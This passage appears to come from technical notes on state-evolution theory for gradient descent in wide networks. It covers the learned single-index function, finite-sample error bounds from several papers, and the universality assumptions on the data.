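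For small $\eta/\delta$ one can expand the squared error around $w^t$. Its derivative with respect to the preactivations is $2D_1$, so

$$
\text{test error}-\text{training error}\;\approx\;\frac{2\eta}{\delta}\sum_{s<t}\mathbb E\big\langle D_1^t,\ \rho_{ts}D_1^s\big\rangle .
$$

The gap is positive when a sample's derivatives at different steps point in similar directions, as they usually do early in training.

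In the example, the test error after two steps is 0.218 and the training error is 0.076. With the output weight frozen at 1, they were 0.227 and 0.082, so training the second layer lowers both slightly here.

For a Gaussian input, the test-error formula follows as it does for a two-layer network. For a non-Gaussian input, the proof replaces the $d$ entries with Gaussian ones, one at a time. Each replacement has the same mean and variance as the original entry, so it changes the expected squared error only through third-order terms. These terms are about $d^{-3/2}$, up to logarithms, because no single first-layer weight is large. All $d$ replacements together change the expected squared error by about $d^{-1/2}$.

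### Many samples per feature

When $\delta$ is large, the memory terms and the sampling noise fade, as they do for a single neuron. What survives is

$$
\begin{aligned}
m_j^{t+1}&=(I+\tau_{tt})\,m_j^t+\theta_{*,j}\,g^t,\\
V_\alpha^{t+1}&=V_\alpha^t-\eta\,\mathbb E\big[\sigma(h_{\alpha-1}^t)(D_\alpha^t)^{\mathsf T}\big]\quad\text{with passes that start from }w^t .
\end{aligned}
$$

This is population gradient descent on all the layers. For the deeper layers one sees it directly, since the second line is a step along the gradient of the expected loss. For the first layer it follows from Stein's lemma. With a Gaussian input $x$ and first-layer weights $W_1$,

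$$
d\;\mathbb E\big[x\,D_1^{\mathsf T}\big]=W_1\,\mathbb E\Big[\frac{\partial D_1}{\partial r}\Big]^{\mathsf T}+\theta_*\,\mathbb E\Big[\frac{\partial D_1}{\partial w^*}\Big]^{\mathsf T},
$$

and multiplying by $-\eta$ gives the two terms of the update for $m$.

Han and Imaizumi prove that the distance between the real weights and the population weights in any layer (divided by $\sqrt d$ in the first) has $p$-th moment at most

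$$
(K\Lambda\varkappa)^c\Big[\max(1,\delta)^c\,d^{-1/c}+\delta^{-1/c}\Big].
$$

The second term shrinks with $\delta$, but the first grows, so the bound is useful only when $d$ is much larger than some unknown power of $\delta$. This is why the limit is taken first in $d$ and then in $\delta$.

The example shows how fast the parameters themselves converge. For general $\delta$, the output weight after two steps is

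$$
a^2=1.125-0.125\Big(\frac1\delta+\frac1{\delta^2}\Big).
$$

The population value of the output weight is 1.125, and the actual value is 1.118 at $\delta=20$ and 1.031 at $\delta=2$. This matches the general estimate in the proof that the recursion's parameters differ from their population counterparts by at most a multiple of $1/\delta$. Between one and about 1.62 samples per feature, the output weight falls below 1, although a larger value would lower the test error for the first layer at that moment.

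*Long-time dynamics and universality of nonconvex gradient descent* (Han, 2025) proves a sharper bound for models without hidden layers. The corresponding distance is at most $\min(d,\delta)^{-1/2}$, up to logarithms and a factor that depends on $t$, and $\delta$ and $d$ can grow at the same time. For a fixed number of steps, Han finds that the population path agrees with the large-$\delta$ limit of state evolution. Neither result settles whether a similar bound holds for networks with trained hidden layers.

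### The function that the trained network computes

The update of $m_j^t$ is linear, and it starts from the initial weights $W_{1,j}^0$. The mean therefore always has the form

$$
m_j^t=\theta_{*,j}\,c^t+H^t\,W_{1,j}^0,
$$

with a vector $c^t\in\mathbb R^q$ and a $q\times q$ matrix $H^t$ that are the same for all features. They follow from S4:

$$
c^{t+1}=c^t+\sum_{s\le t}\tau_{ts}c^s+g^t,\qquad H^{t+1}=H^t+\sum_{s\le t}\tau_{ts}H^s,\qquad c^0=0,\quad H^0=I .
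$$

This is also the economical way to run the recursion, because one never has to store the $d\times q$ matrix of means.

Now give the trained network a new Gaussian input $x$. Its output has approximately the distribution of

$$
f_{V^t}\Big(c^t\,\langle x,\theta_*\rangle+H^t(W_1^0)^{\mathsf T}x+\Omega_{tt}^{1/2}Z\Big),
$$

where $Z$ is a standard normal vector in $\mathbb R^q$, independent of $x$. Han and Imaizumi call $f_{V^t}$ the effective link and the combination of $\theta_*$ and $W_1^0$ inside it the effective signal. They prove closeness in the bounded-Lipschitz distance, which compares the averages of bounded Lipschitz functions under the two distributions, for almost every draw of the training data.

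A trained network always gives the same output for the same $x$. But its first-layer weights contain accumulated sampling noise, and the inner product of that noise with a fresh $x$ behaves like an independent Gaussian variable. In the example after two steps, the output is distributed like $0.645\,\langle x,\theta_*\rangle+0.302\,Z$. The first coefficient is below 1 because training has run for only two steps, and the second comes from having only two samples per feature. The noise term disappears as $\delta$ grows.

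Han and Imaizumi describe the learned function as again a single-index function. This is fair if the initial first-layer weights are zero or $H^t$ has become small. Otherwise the output also depends on the $q$ projections of $x$ on the initial weights, which carry no information about $\theta_*$, and "multi-index" would be more accurate. More importantly, the true link $\varphi$ enters only through a few deterministic quantities, namely $c^t$, $H^t$, $\Omega_{tt}$ and $V^t$, even though the network generally cannot represent $\varphi$ exactly. Similar descriptions were known for regularized regression estimators, but those concern the minimizer of a convex problem in a correctly specified model, whereas this one holds at each step of training.

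The vector $c^t$ therefore contains all the network's information about the hidden direction. If $\varphi$ is even, as in phase retrieval, and the initial weights have no overlap with $\theta_*$, then $c^t$ stays at zero. As long as $c^t=0$, the variables $w^0,\dots,w^t$ are independent of $w^*$, and $D_1^t$ depends on $w^*$ only through $\varphi(w^*)$. Its derivative in $w^*$ is then an odd function of $w^*$ and averages to zero, so $g^t=0$ and $c^{t+1}=0$. The lower bound of Celentano, Montanari and Wu already ruled out progress for row-separable first-order methods in this case, and the recursion extends that conclusion to networks that train all their layers. For the cubic link $z^3-3z$, the first pull $g^0$ is also zero, since $\varphi'$ has mean zero, but $g^1$ is nonzero with a suitable activation, which agrees with the earlier experiment on reused batches. At $\delta=\infty$ the memory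 term is absent and $c^t$ stays at zero.

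## Finite-sample error bounds at a fixed number of steps

State evolution gives the limits of the training and test errors as $n$ and $d$ grow. On a finite dataset the errors differ somewhat from these limits, and in the noiseless regression example ($\delta=2$, $\eta=0.5$, starting from zero) one can calculate by how much after the first step. With Gaussian data, split the gradient into its component along $\theta_*$ and the rest. The test error after one step is then

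$$
\Big(1-\frac{Q_1}{4}\Big)^2+\frac{Q_1Q_2}{16},
$$

where $Q_1=\|X\theta_*\|^2/d$ has mean 2 and standard deviation $2/\sqrt d$. The independent variable $Q_2$ has mean close to 1 and standard deviation close to $\sqrt{2/d}$. Setting $Q_1=2$ and $Q_2=1$ gives the predicted value of 0.375. To first order, the test error has a standard deviation of $0.41/\sqrt d$ around it, which is 0.013 at $d=1000$ and 0.0004 at $d=10^6$.

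No such formula is available for several steps of a nonlinear algorithm, so the theorems bound the error instead. The best bounds recover the factor $1/\sqrt d$, but their constants are so large that they are rarely useful at the size of a real dataset.

### What a bound can control

The most common kind of bound limits the difference between an average over coordinates, $\frac1N\sum_i\psi(x_{1,i},\dots,x_{t,i})$, and the expectation that state evolution predicts. Examples of such averages are the test error and the overlap with $\theta_*$. The bound gives no information about any particular coordinate, because changing one coordinate in a million barely changes the average.

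An entrywise bound concerns the distribution of each coordinate over repeated draws of the dataset. In the regression example, a weight with $\theta_{*,i}=1$ is approximately normal after one step, with mean 0.5 and variance 0.125, so it is positive with probability 0.92. An average bound implies that about 92% of such weights are positive on one dataset, while an entrywise bound implies that one of these weights, such as the one on feature 17, is positive in about 92% of datasets.

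One can also compare the whole iterate with the Gaussian process from state evolution. This requires a coupling, which constructs both random vectors from the same source of randomness so that their difference is defined. A coupling bound limits the length of that difference.

A coupling bound implies an average bound. If $\psi$ is a pseudo-Lipschitz function of one variable with constant $L$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

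$$
\Big|\frac1N\sum_i\psi(x_i)-\frac1N\sum_i\psi(\bar x_i)\Big|\le L\Big(1+\frac{\|x\|+\|\bar x\|}{\sqrt N}\Big)\frac{\|x-\bar x\|}{\sqrt N}.
$$

If the distance $\|x-\bar x\|$ stays bounded as $N$ grows, the averages differ by at most order $1/\sqrt N$. But a coupling bound does not guarantee that the difference in every coordinate is small, since one coordinate could account for the entire distance.

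### Averages over coordinates

For AMP in linear regression, Rush and Venkataramanan (2016), in *Finite Sample Analysis of Approximate Message Passing Algorithms*, proved a bound at finite $n$, where earlier proofs had given only limits. The data matrix is Gaussian, and the signal and the noise have independent sub-Gaussian coordinates. Let $S_t$ be the function that AMP applies to each coordinate at step $t$, and $\Theta+\tau_tG$ the noisy signal that state evolution predicts as its input. For any tolerance $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1,

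$$
\mathbb P\left(\Big|\frac1d\sum_{i=1}^d\psi(\hat\theta_i^{t+1},\theta_{*,i})-\mathbb E\,\psi\big(S_t(\Theta+\tau_tG),\Theta\big)\Big|\ge\varepsilon\right)\le K_te^{-\kappa_tn\varepsilon^2},
$$

$$
K_t=C^{2t}(t!)^{10},\qquad \kappa_t=\frac{1}{c^{2t}(t!)^{22}}.
$$

The probability that the error exceeds a fixed size falls exponentially in $n$. Equivalently, at a fixed confidence level the error is of order $1/\sqrt n$. The theorem covers the algorithm only up to a stopping time, when the predicted error is very small or has nearly stopped decreasing. After that, successive iterates are almost identical, so their covariance matrix is almost singular. The conditioning proof inverts this matrix, and inverting it when it is almost singular would magnify small errors.

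The factorials make the bound useless after a few steps. If the unspecified constants $C$ and $c$ were both 1, the right-hand side at $t=5$ would be below 1 only for $n$ above about $3\times10^{47}$, even with a tolerance close to 1. In simulations that Rush and Venkataramanan cite, AMP agrees very well with state evolution when $n$ is only several hundred. They did not optimize the constants, but they believe that any proof by induction on the steps will contain factorials of $t$.

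In their paper on saddle updates, Celentano and colleagues prove a bound that applies to gradient descent directly. The matrix $X$ is again Gaussian, but the functions in the algorithm may be non-separable as long as they are Lipschitz. If all $t$ updates are first-order, then with probability at least $1-\nu$ the error in a pseudo-Lipschitz average is at most

$$
C_{\rm SE}\,(t!)^2\left(\frac{\log(10t^2/\nu)}{n}\right)^{1/2}.
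$$

The constant $C_{\rm SE}$ depends on the state evolution and may grow with $t$. For $t=5$, $n=10^6$ and a failure probability of 5%, the remaining factors in the bound multiply to about 42. The bound is weaker for gradient descent because each gradient step takes two rounds in the framework. Five gradient steps need ten rounds, and $(10!)^2$ is about $1.3\times10^{13}$.

The theorem also assumes that the covariance matrices of the iterates are invertible. Their own conversion of gradient descent strictly speaking violates this, since half of each round only copies an earlier vector, and a repeated vector makes the matrix singular. Storing fresh random noise instead of the copy should fix this, because the framework allows auxiliary noise. Celentano and colleagues also expect that other known methods can remove the assumption.

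Saddle updates weaken the rate. The general theorem replaces the exponent $1/2$ by $2^{-t}$, but its proof gives the better exponent $2^{-k}$ when $k\ge1$ of the updates are saddle updates. The exponent is therefore still $1/2$ with one saddle update but falls to $1/32$ with five. Celentano and colleagues regard this loss as an artifact of their proof, which applies a Gaussian comparison inequality once per saddle update and loses accuracy each time. For first-order updates, they argue that the exponent $1/2$ is the best possible in general. The regression example is consistent with this, since its test error already fluctuates by order $1/\sqrt d$ after one step.

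### The distribution of each coordinate

Han proved an entrywise bound for general first-order methods. The matrix is symmetric with independent sub-Gaussian entries, whose variances may differ. The functions are row-separable with bounded derivatives up to third order. For a smooth test function $\psi$ and the comparison process $\bar x_1,\dots,\bar x_t$ from state evolution,

$$
\max_{i\le N}\Big|\mathbb E\,\psi(x_{1,i},\dots,x_{t,i})-\mathbb E\,\psi(\bar x_{1,i},\dots,\bar x_{t,i})\Big|\le (C\log N)^{ct^5}\,N^{-1/c^t}.
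$$

The same rate holds for a rectangular data matrix when $n$ and $d$ are of comparable size. The theorem also covers the joint distribution of any fixed number of coordinates. A separate version bounds averages and requires only that the functions be Lipschitz.

Each coordinate has its own predicted distribution, which can depend on its starting value and on the variances in its row of the matrix. The theorem can therefore be used to study individual weights, such as how far gradient descent's estimate of a particular coefficient is likely to be from the true value.

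The exponent $1/c^t$ shrinks very quickly as $t$ grows. For example, with $c=2$ and $t=5$, $N^{-1/32}$ is about 0.65 at $N=10^6$, so this factor reduces the bound by only about a third. The logarithmic factor weakens the bound much more. With $C=1$ and the same $c$ and $t$, its exponent is 6,250, and the bound falls below 1 only when $N$ has about 1.3 million digits. With the same constants and $N=10^6$, the bound is 0.19 after one step but exceeds $10^{70}$ after two.

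The slow rate comes from the Gaussian part of the argument, since replacing one distribution of the entries by another adds an error of only about $N^{-1/2}$. Han first expresses the iterates through AMP and then applies an entrywise theorem for AMP with a Gaussian matrix. The covariance matrix of the AMP iterates becomes more singular as the number of steps grows, a difficulty that Rush and Venkataramanan avoid with their stopping rule.

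### Coupling the iterates to the Gaussian process

Reeves obtains a much better dependence on $N$ for Gaussian matrices by comparing entire vectors. The algorithm is $x_t=Af_t(x_{<t})+g_t(x_{<t})$ with a symmetric Gaussian matrix $A$, and the comparison process is $\bar x_t=m_t(\bar x_{<t})+z_t$, with the drift $m_t$ and noise covariances $\Sigma_{st}$ from state evolution. If $f_t$ and $g_t$ are Lipschitz and $\Sigma$ is positive definite, there is a coupling with

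$$
\mathbb P\Big(\max_{s\le t}\|x_s-\bar x_s\|\ge C\sqrt r\Big)\le 2e^{-r}\qquad\text{for }0\le r\le N.
$$

The constant $C$ depends on the number of steps, the Lipschitz constant and the largest and smallest eigenvalues of $\Sigma$, but not on $N$. For comparison, the convergence theorem of Berthier and colleagues is equivalent to the existence of a coupling whose distance grows more slowly than $\sqrt N$, but it gives no rate.

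To build the coupling, Reeves runs the comparison process and constructs its noise from $A$. Let $p_t$ be the part of $f_t(\bar x_{<t})$ orthogonal to $p_1,\dots,p_{t-1}$, rescaled to length $\sqrt N$. The vector $Ap_t$ behaves like a fresh standard Gaussian vector except along $p_1,\dots,p_t$. Its components along the earlier $p_s$ are already determined by $Ap_s$, since the symmetry of $A$ gives $\langle p_s,Ap_t\rangle=\langle Ap_s,p_t\rangle$. Its component along $p_t$ has variance 2 instead of 1.

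Reeves repairs both defects with an independent copy $A'$ of the matrix:

$$
h_t=Ap_t+\sum_{s<t}\Big(A'_{st}-\frac{\langle p_s,Ap_t\rangle}{N}\Big)p_s+\frac12\Big(A'_{tt}-\frac{\langle p_t,Ap_t\rangle}{N}\Big)p_t .
$$

The sum replaces the components along earlier directions with fresh noise. The last term replaces half of the component along $p_t$ with fresh noise, so that the component's variance becomes $\frac12+\frac12=1$. The vectors $h_1,h_2,\dots$ are then exactly independent standard Gaussians for any $N$. Suitable combinations of them have the covariances $\Sigma_{st}$ and serve as the noise $z_t$.

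The removed components contain the bias from reusing $A$, so they are not small, but the drift $m_t$ adds back their predicted value. The remaining error comes from a few coefficients that each differ from their prediction by about $1/\sqrt N$. Each coefficient multiplies a vector of length $\sqrt N$, so it contributes an error of order one to the whole vector.

The first step of power iteration on the all-ones vector shows this directly. Here $p_1=\mathbf 1$ and $x_1=A\mathbf 1$, while

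$$
\bar x_1=A\mathbf 1+\frac12\Big(A'_{11}-\frac{\langle\mathbf 1,A\mathbf 1\rangle}{N}\Big)\mathbf 1 .
$$

The coupling shifts every coordinate by the same random number, which has variance $1/N$, so the expected squared distance is exactly 1. At $N=10^6$, each coordinate typically shifts by 0.001.

The comparison process satisfies the algorithm's update rule up to a residual of order one at each step. The largest singular value of $A$ is close to 2 and very rarely exceeds 4, so each later step multiplies the accumulated distance by at most $1+4L_f+L_g$, where $L_f$ and $L_g$ are the Lipschitz constants. After $t$ steps this gives the stability factor $(1+4L_f+L_g)^{t-1}$. The proof makes this comparison once for the whole run instead of re-estimating every error by induction, so it produces no factorial for a fixed Lipschitz constant.

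Dividing the theorem's bound by $\sqrt N$ shows that, with probability at least $1-2e^{-r}$, the root-mean-square difference between the coordinates of $x_t$ and their Gaussian counterparts is at most $C\sqrt{r/N}$. Raising $r$ from 3 to 12 doubles this bound and lowers the failure probability from 10% to about one in 80,000. If $C\sqrt r=10$ and $N=10^6$, the root-mean-square difference is at most 0.01, so at most 10,000 coordinates can differ by more than 0.1, though the theorem does not identify which ones.

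Because the functions may mix coordinates, the theorem also covers correlated data. A Gaussian matrix with correlated rows and columns is a matrix with independent entries multiplied on both sides by fixed matrices. One can absorb those matrices into $f_t$ and $g_t$, which may then mix coordinates even if the original functions were row-separable.

Reeves also relaxes the Lipschitz condition by letting the constant grow with the average size of the input, measured by $\|x\|/\sqrt N$. The relaxed condition still excludes squaring each coordinate, because one very large coordinate can change the output a lot while barely changing the average. The squared loss with a curved activation and unbounded labels causes the same problem. For Gaussian label noise, one could cap the derivatives at a power of $\log n$, as Han and Imaizumi do. At a fixed number of steps, this should increase the error bound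 by only a further power of $\log n$, provided that $\Sigma$ stays well conditioned.

### Why the distance does not shrink

No coupling can make the distance go to zero in general. The simplest example is a single step $x=Af$ with a fixed vector $f$. Let $\alpha^2=\|f\|^2/N$ and $u=f/\|f\|$. Since $A_{ij}=A_{ji}$, the entry $A_{ij}$ contributes to both $x_i$ and $x_j$, which gives them covariance $f_if_j/N$. The diagonal entries have twice the variance of the others, so the full covariance matrix is

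$$
\mathrm{Cov}(x)=\alpha^2\,(I+uu^{\mathsf T}).
$$

State evolution assigns the covariance $\alpha^2I$. The two agree in every direction orthogonal to $f$, but along $f$ the variance of $x$ is $2\alpha^2$ instead of $\alpha^2$. The best coupling leaves the other components alone and divides the component along $f$ by $\sqrt2$. The expected squared distance is then

$$
\big(\sqrt2\,\alpha-\alpha\big)^2=(\sqrt2-1)^2\alpha^2\approx0.17\,\alpha^2 ,
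$$

which does not depend on $N$. Choosing a slightly larger variance for the comparison process lowers this only by a factor of $1-1/N$. For the all-ones vector, the smallest possible root-mean-square distance is 0.41, against 1 for Reeves's explicit coupling.

Reeves proves the lower bound for several steps when every $f_t$ is a fixed vector and $g_t$ is linear. An example is $x_t=Af_t+2x_{t-1}$, where the five vectors $f_t$ are orthogonal and have length $\sqrt N$. Any coupling of the five iterates has a root-mean-square distance of at least 8.8. Reeves's general upper bound, which has no unspecified constants in this case, is about 3,700 and holds with probability at least 85%. At $N=10^6$, the bounds are 0.009 and 3.7 per coordinate, while a typical coordinate of the last iterate has magnitude about 18. The upper bound therefore limits the error to about 20% of a typical coordinate,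 but the lower bound does not rule out an error as small as about 0.05%.

The argument does not carry over directly to a rectangular data matrix. If $X$ is $n\times d$ with independent Gaussian entries and $f$ is fixed, the coordinates of $Xf$ are exactly independent with equal variances, so no direction has doubled variance and one multiplication introduces no error. Reeves extends the upper bounds to rectangular matrices but does not work out a lower bound for them.

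The doubling returns after one complete gradient step, at least in linear regression. A step uses $X^{\mathsf T}X\theta_*$, whose component along $\theta_*$ is proportional to $\|X\theta_*\|^2$. This is a sum of $n$ squared Gaussian variables, and the square of a standard normal variable has variance 2. With $\delta=2$ and $\eta=0.5$, the signal error $e^1$ has variance 0.25 along $\theta_*$, while its variance under state evolution is 0.125. As $d$ grows, the expected squared distance in any coupling is therefore at least about $(\sqrt2-1)^2\times0.125=0.021$, so gradient descent on a rectangular matrix has the same limitation.

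### A comparison theorem for Gaussian mixtures

All these results concern data with mean zero. Panahi (2026), in *A Gaussian Comparison Theorem for Training Dynamics in Machine Learning*, studies training on Gaussian mixtures, in which each group of samples has its own mean and covariance. The analysis uses Gordon's comparison theorem, a tool from convex problems that relates the expected minima or maxima of two Gaussian processes by comparing their covariances. Celentano and colleagues use a sequential version of this theorem for saddle updates.

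Training on a non-convex loss need not reach a minimum, so Panahi applies the comparison to equations instead. The unknown $\xi$ contains every product with the data matrix computed during a run. Requiring each product to have the correct value gives the equation $\phi(\xi)+\rho_0(\xi)=0$, where $\phi$ is a Gaussian process and $\rho_0$ is deterministic. Each step depends only on earlier ones, so the equation has exactly one solution, which consists of the products from the training run.

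If a second Gaussian process $\psi$ has the same covariance as $\phi$ at every point, and certain products of the processes with their derivatives also have equal expectations, then interpolating between the two processes shows that their solutions have the same distribution. Panahi constructs a $\psi$ whose solution resembles the dynamical mean-field equations, but with random covariances and memory coefficients instead of deterministic ones.

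The result is an exact equality at finite size, but it describes a modified training run with extra noise of strength $\sigma>0$ and further random terms proportional to $\sqrt{(1+z^2)/n}$, where $z$ is a free real parameter. For the original algorithm, Panahi proves convergence to the mean-field limit at a fixed number of steps. The proof assumes that the update functions are Lipschitz, that the limiting equations have a solution, and that the relevant inner products concentrate around their means. The error in the expectation of any bounded Lipschitz function goes to zero, but the theorem gives no explicit rate.

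Removing the extra terms at finite $n$ would require $\sigma=0$ and $z^2=-1$, which no real $z$ satisfies. Panahi conjectures that one can compute expectations for real $z$ and extend the resulting formula to $z=\sqrt{-1}$. This would allow repeated corrections to the mean-field prediction, with the error expected to be of order $1/n^r$ after $r$ rounds.

Panahi tested the first correction on a perceptron with $n=d=2000$ and two classes, averaging over 100,000 simulated runs. The predicted variance was close to the measured variance for a smooth activation but inaccurate for ReLU, which has a kink at zero. If the conjecture holds, the method would estimate the actual size of the finite-sample fluctuations, which the worst-case bounds cannot do.

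### What the bounds guarantee at realistic sizes

| Result | Matrix | Functions allowed | Quantity controlled | Rate at fixed $t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rush and Venkataramanan | Gaussian, $n\times d$ | AMP with row-separable Lipschitz functions | Average over coordinates | $n^{-1/2}$, with exponentially small failure probability |
| Celentano and colleagues | Gaussian, $n\times d$ | Lipschitz, possibly non-separable; also saddle updates | Pseudo-Lipschitz averages | $n^{-1/2}$, or $n^{-2^{-k}}$ with $k\ge1$ saddle updates |
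| Han | Independent sub-Gaussian entries, symmetric or $n\times d$ | Row-separable with three bounded derivatives | Distribution of each coordinate | $N^{-1/c^t}$ times a power of $\log N$ |
| Reeves | Symmetric Gaussian, with extensions to rectangular and correlated ones | Lipschitz, possibly non-separable | Distance to a coupled process | Order 1 for the vector, $N^{-1/2}$ per coordinate |
| Panahi | Gaussian mixture | Lipschitz and differentiable, possibly non-separable | Expected bounded Lipschitz functions of the run | Goes to zero, no explicit rate |

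For Gaussian data and Lipschitz functions, the error at a fixed number of steps is at most of order $1/\sqrt n$, so quadrupling $n$ and $d$ halves the bound. For other data distributions, the guaranteed rate is Han's, which is much slower. The bound for networks with several trained layers also shrinks only as an unspecified small power of $d$.

None of the general bounds gives a usable margin of error after several steps at the size of an ordinary dataset. For example, in Reeves's bound with five steps and Lipschitz constants equal to 1, the stability factor is $6^4=1296$. Multiplying it by $N^{-1/2}=0.001$ at $N=10^6$ gives an error of 1.3 per coordinate, which is as large as a typical coordinate even without the bound's other constants. One of these is the cube of a number that combines the Lipschitz constants, the number of steps and the condition number of $\Sigma$. Even if the drift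 is also 1-Lipschitz and the condition number is 1, that cube is about 1.4 million.

These constants describe the worst algorithm in the class, and gradient descent can be far more stable. Five gradient steps become eleven steps in the symmetric form, and with Lipschitz constants of 1 the stability factor is $6^{10}$, or about 60 million. But in the regression example, each gradient step multiplies a disturbance of the weights by the matrix $I-0.5S$, whose eigenvalues lie between about $-0.46$ and $0.96$, so the disturbance shrinks at every step. The general bound does not capture this because it adds the separate Lipschitz constants of $f_t$ and $g_t$, which does not account for the cancellation between the old weights and the gradient. Reeves notes that this part of the bound can be sharpened under more detailed assumptions.

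A bound specific to gradient descent could therefore be much smaller, but it would have to use the stability of the particular loss and step size. Until such bounds exist, the practical way to find the error for a given network at $d=1000$ is to train it on many simulated datasets and measure the spread.

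## Assumptions on the data, the activation and the initialization

Some of the assumptions behind these theorems only make the proofs work. Others are essential, because state evolution gives wrong predictions without them. The theorem of Han and Imaizumi for networks with several trained layers has five numbered conditions:

- A1: the ratio $n/d$ lies between $1/K$ and $K$ for some constant $K$.
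- A2: the entries of $X$ are independent and sub-Gaussian, with mean zero and variance $1/d$. They need not all have the same distribution.
- A3: the step sizes stay below a constant.
- A4: the activations have four continuous derivatives, all of them bounded.
- A5: the link function $\varphi$ has three continuous derivatives, and neither $\varphi$ nor these derivatives grow faster than a power of their argument.

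A1 and A3 only set the scale of the problem. The other three assumptions exclude many realistic datasets and networks, and a further condition restricts the initial weights.

### Universality and its proof

State evolution comes from calculations with Gaussian matrices, yet A2 allows other distributions. Universality justifies this. Take a general first-order method in the symmetric form and run it from the same starting point on two random $N\times N$ matrices $A$ and $B$. Both have independent sub-Gaussian entries with mean zero, and $A_{ij}$ has the same variance as $B_{ij}$ for every $i$ and $j$. Han proved that, for smooth update functions and a smooth test function $\psi$,

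$$
\max_{i\le N}\Big|\mathbb E\,\psi\big(x_{t,i}(A)\big)-\mathbb E\,\psi\big(x_{t,i}(B)\big)\Big|\le (C\log N)^{ct^3}\,N^{-1/2},
$$

where $C$ grows with the largest entry of the starting vector. If $B$ is Gaussian, the bound extends the Gaussian prediction to $A$. The same result holds for a rectangular data matrix.

The factor $N^{-1/2}$ cannot be improved. Each coordinate of $A\mathbf 1$ is the sum of a row of $A$. If the entries of $\sqrt N A$ have third moment $\gamma$, this sum has third moment $\gamma/\sqrt N$, while for a Gaussian matrix it is zero. The logarithmic factor can make the bound very large. With $C=c=1$ and $N=10^6$, the bound is 0.014 after one step but above a million after two.

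The proof uses a method that Lindeberg devised for the central limit theorem. It changes $A$ into $B$ one entry at a time (together with its mirror image) and adds up the effects. Let $h(a)$ be the value of $\psi(x_{t,k})$ when the entry being replaced equals $a$. By Taylor's theorem,

$$
\mathbb E\,h(a)=\mathbb E\,h(0)+\mathbb E[a]\,\mathbb E\,h'(0)+\tfrac12\mathbb E[a^2]\,\mathbb E\,h''(0)+\text{a third-order remainder}.
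$$

The expectations factor because $a$ is independent of all the other entries. The means and variances match, so only the remainders differ between the two matrices. Each remainder contains $a^3$, which has size about $N^{-3/2}$. Over about $N^2/2$ replacements, the errors could add up to order $\sqrt N$ if the third derivatives were of order one.

They are usually much smaller, because a single matrix entry has little influence on most coordinates. Two steps of power iteration from a vector $v$ show this:

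$$
\frac{\partial (A^2v)}{\partial A_{ij}}=(Av)_j\,e_i+(Av)_i\,e_j+v_j\,A_{\cdot i}+v_i\,A_{\cdot j},
$$

where $e_i$ is the $i$-th unit vector and $A_{\cdot i}$ the $i$-th column of $A$. The derivative is of order one in coordinates $i$ and $j$ and of order $N^{-1/2}$ everywhere else.

For a given coordinate $k$, only $N$ of the replacements involve row $k$, and together they contribute about $N^{-1/2}$. For the other replacements, most terms in the third derivative of $\psi(x_{t,k})$ are products of at least two small derivatives, so each is at most about $1/N$ and together they also add up to $N^{-1/2}$. The exception is the term with the third derivative of the iterate itself, which can be as large as $N^{-1/2}$ for each replacement. Adding up absolute values would leave an error of order one, so Han bounds the sum as a whole, since its terms largely cancel.

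These estimates require the iterates to be delocalized and no single entry of the matrix to have much influence. This is difficult to prove because the iterates depend on those same entries. To get around this, Han runs the algorithm again with a few rows and columns of $A$ set to zero. The new iterates differ from the old ones by a vector whose length is at most a power of $\log N$, while the iterates have length about $\sqrt N$. The new iterates are independent of the removed rows, so standard concentration inequalities control their products with those rows.

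After several steps, the derivatives contain sums over long chains of entries such as $A_{k\ell_1}A_{\ell_1\ell_2}A_{\ell_2i}$, multiplied by functions of the iterates. Leaving out rows and columns of $A$ reduces a bound on such a chain to bounds on shorter chains, and the proof repeats this step until no chain is left.

For gradient flow, Celentano and colleagues rely on the 2021 theorem of Chen and Lam, which covers only averages over the coordinates of AMP iterates and gives no convergence rate. Han's version for averages includes a rate, but because it requires only Lipschitz update functions, its proof first smooths them, which slows the rate to $N^{-1/(Ct^3)}$ times a power of $\log N$.

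### When universality fails

Universality fails if a single feature dominates. Let $\theta_*=(\sqrt d,0,\dots,0)$, which has squared length $d$ as before. The projection $\langle x_i,\theta_*\rangle=\sqrt d\,X_{i1}$ is a single rescaled entry of the data matrix, not a sum over many features, so it need not be approximately normal. In noiseless phase retrieval, the labels are squares of normal variables if the inputs are Gaussian, but if the input entries are $\pm1/\sqrt d$ with equal probability, every label is 1 and contains no information about $\theta_*$.

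The theorems exclude this case in different ways. Han and Imaizumi's error bound grows with the largest entry of $\theta_*$, which is $\sqrt d$ here. Celentano and colleagues require the histogram of the entries to converge together with its second moment, but here the histogram concentrates at zero while the mean square stays at 1. The failure is real and could affect any dataset whose labels depend on a few non-Gaussian features. It also helps explain why universality needs extra conditions for non-separable functions, which can turn an evenly spread vector into one with a single large coordinate during a run.

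Heavy tails cause a different failure. If the probability that $|\sqrt d\,X_{ij}|$ exceeds $s$ falls like $s^{-3}$, the variance is still finite, but the largest of the $nd$ entries of $\sqrt d\,X$ grows like $d^{2/3}$. The largest entry of $X$ then has size about $d^{1/6}$, so $X^{\mathsf T}X/\delta$ has an eigenvalue of order $d^{1/3}$. In noiseless linear regression with a fixed step size, this makes the test error of gradient descent diverge at the second step as $d$ grows. However, the sub-Gaussian condition is probably stricter than necessary, because the largest singular value of $X$ stays bounded for i.i.d. entries with a finite fourth moment.

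The entries must also have mean zero. If each has a mean of 0.1 standard deviations, $d=1000$ and $\delta=2$, the largest eigenvalue of $X^{\mathsf T}X/\delta$ is about 12 instead of 2.9. Training then diverges for linear regression with $\eta=0.5$, which is unstable for eigenvalues above 4. In practice, subtracting each feature's average can avoid this.

### Structured data

**Unequal variances.** Han's theorems allow the variances of the entries to differ, in which case state evolution has separate covariances and memory coefficients for each row. In the noiseless regression example with $\delta=2$ and $\eta=0.5$, if half the features have variance $1.5/d$ and the other half $0.5/d$, the mean squared error of a weight after one step is 0.25 on the high-variance features and 0.625 on the low-variance ones. The test error is 0.344, compared with 0.375 for equal variances.

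**Correlated features.** Reeves's coupling theorem covers correlated Gaussian features because the correlations can be absorbed into the update functions. If the underlying independent entries are not Gaussian, absorbing the correlations generally produces non-separable functions, to which Han's universality theorem does not apply.

**Gaussian mixtures.** In Panahi's mixture model, an input's cluster determines its label, and several clusters may share a label. In the limit, the preactivation of a sample is its cluster's mean projected on the weights, plus Gaussian noise and a memory term. The noise covariance and the memory coefficients differ between clusters. On the feature side, each gradient also contains the cluster means, each weighted by the sum of the loss derivatives over that cluster's samples.

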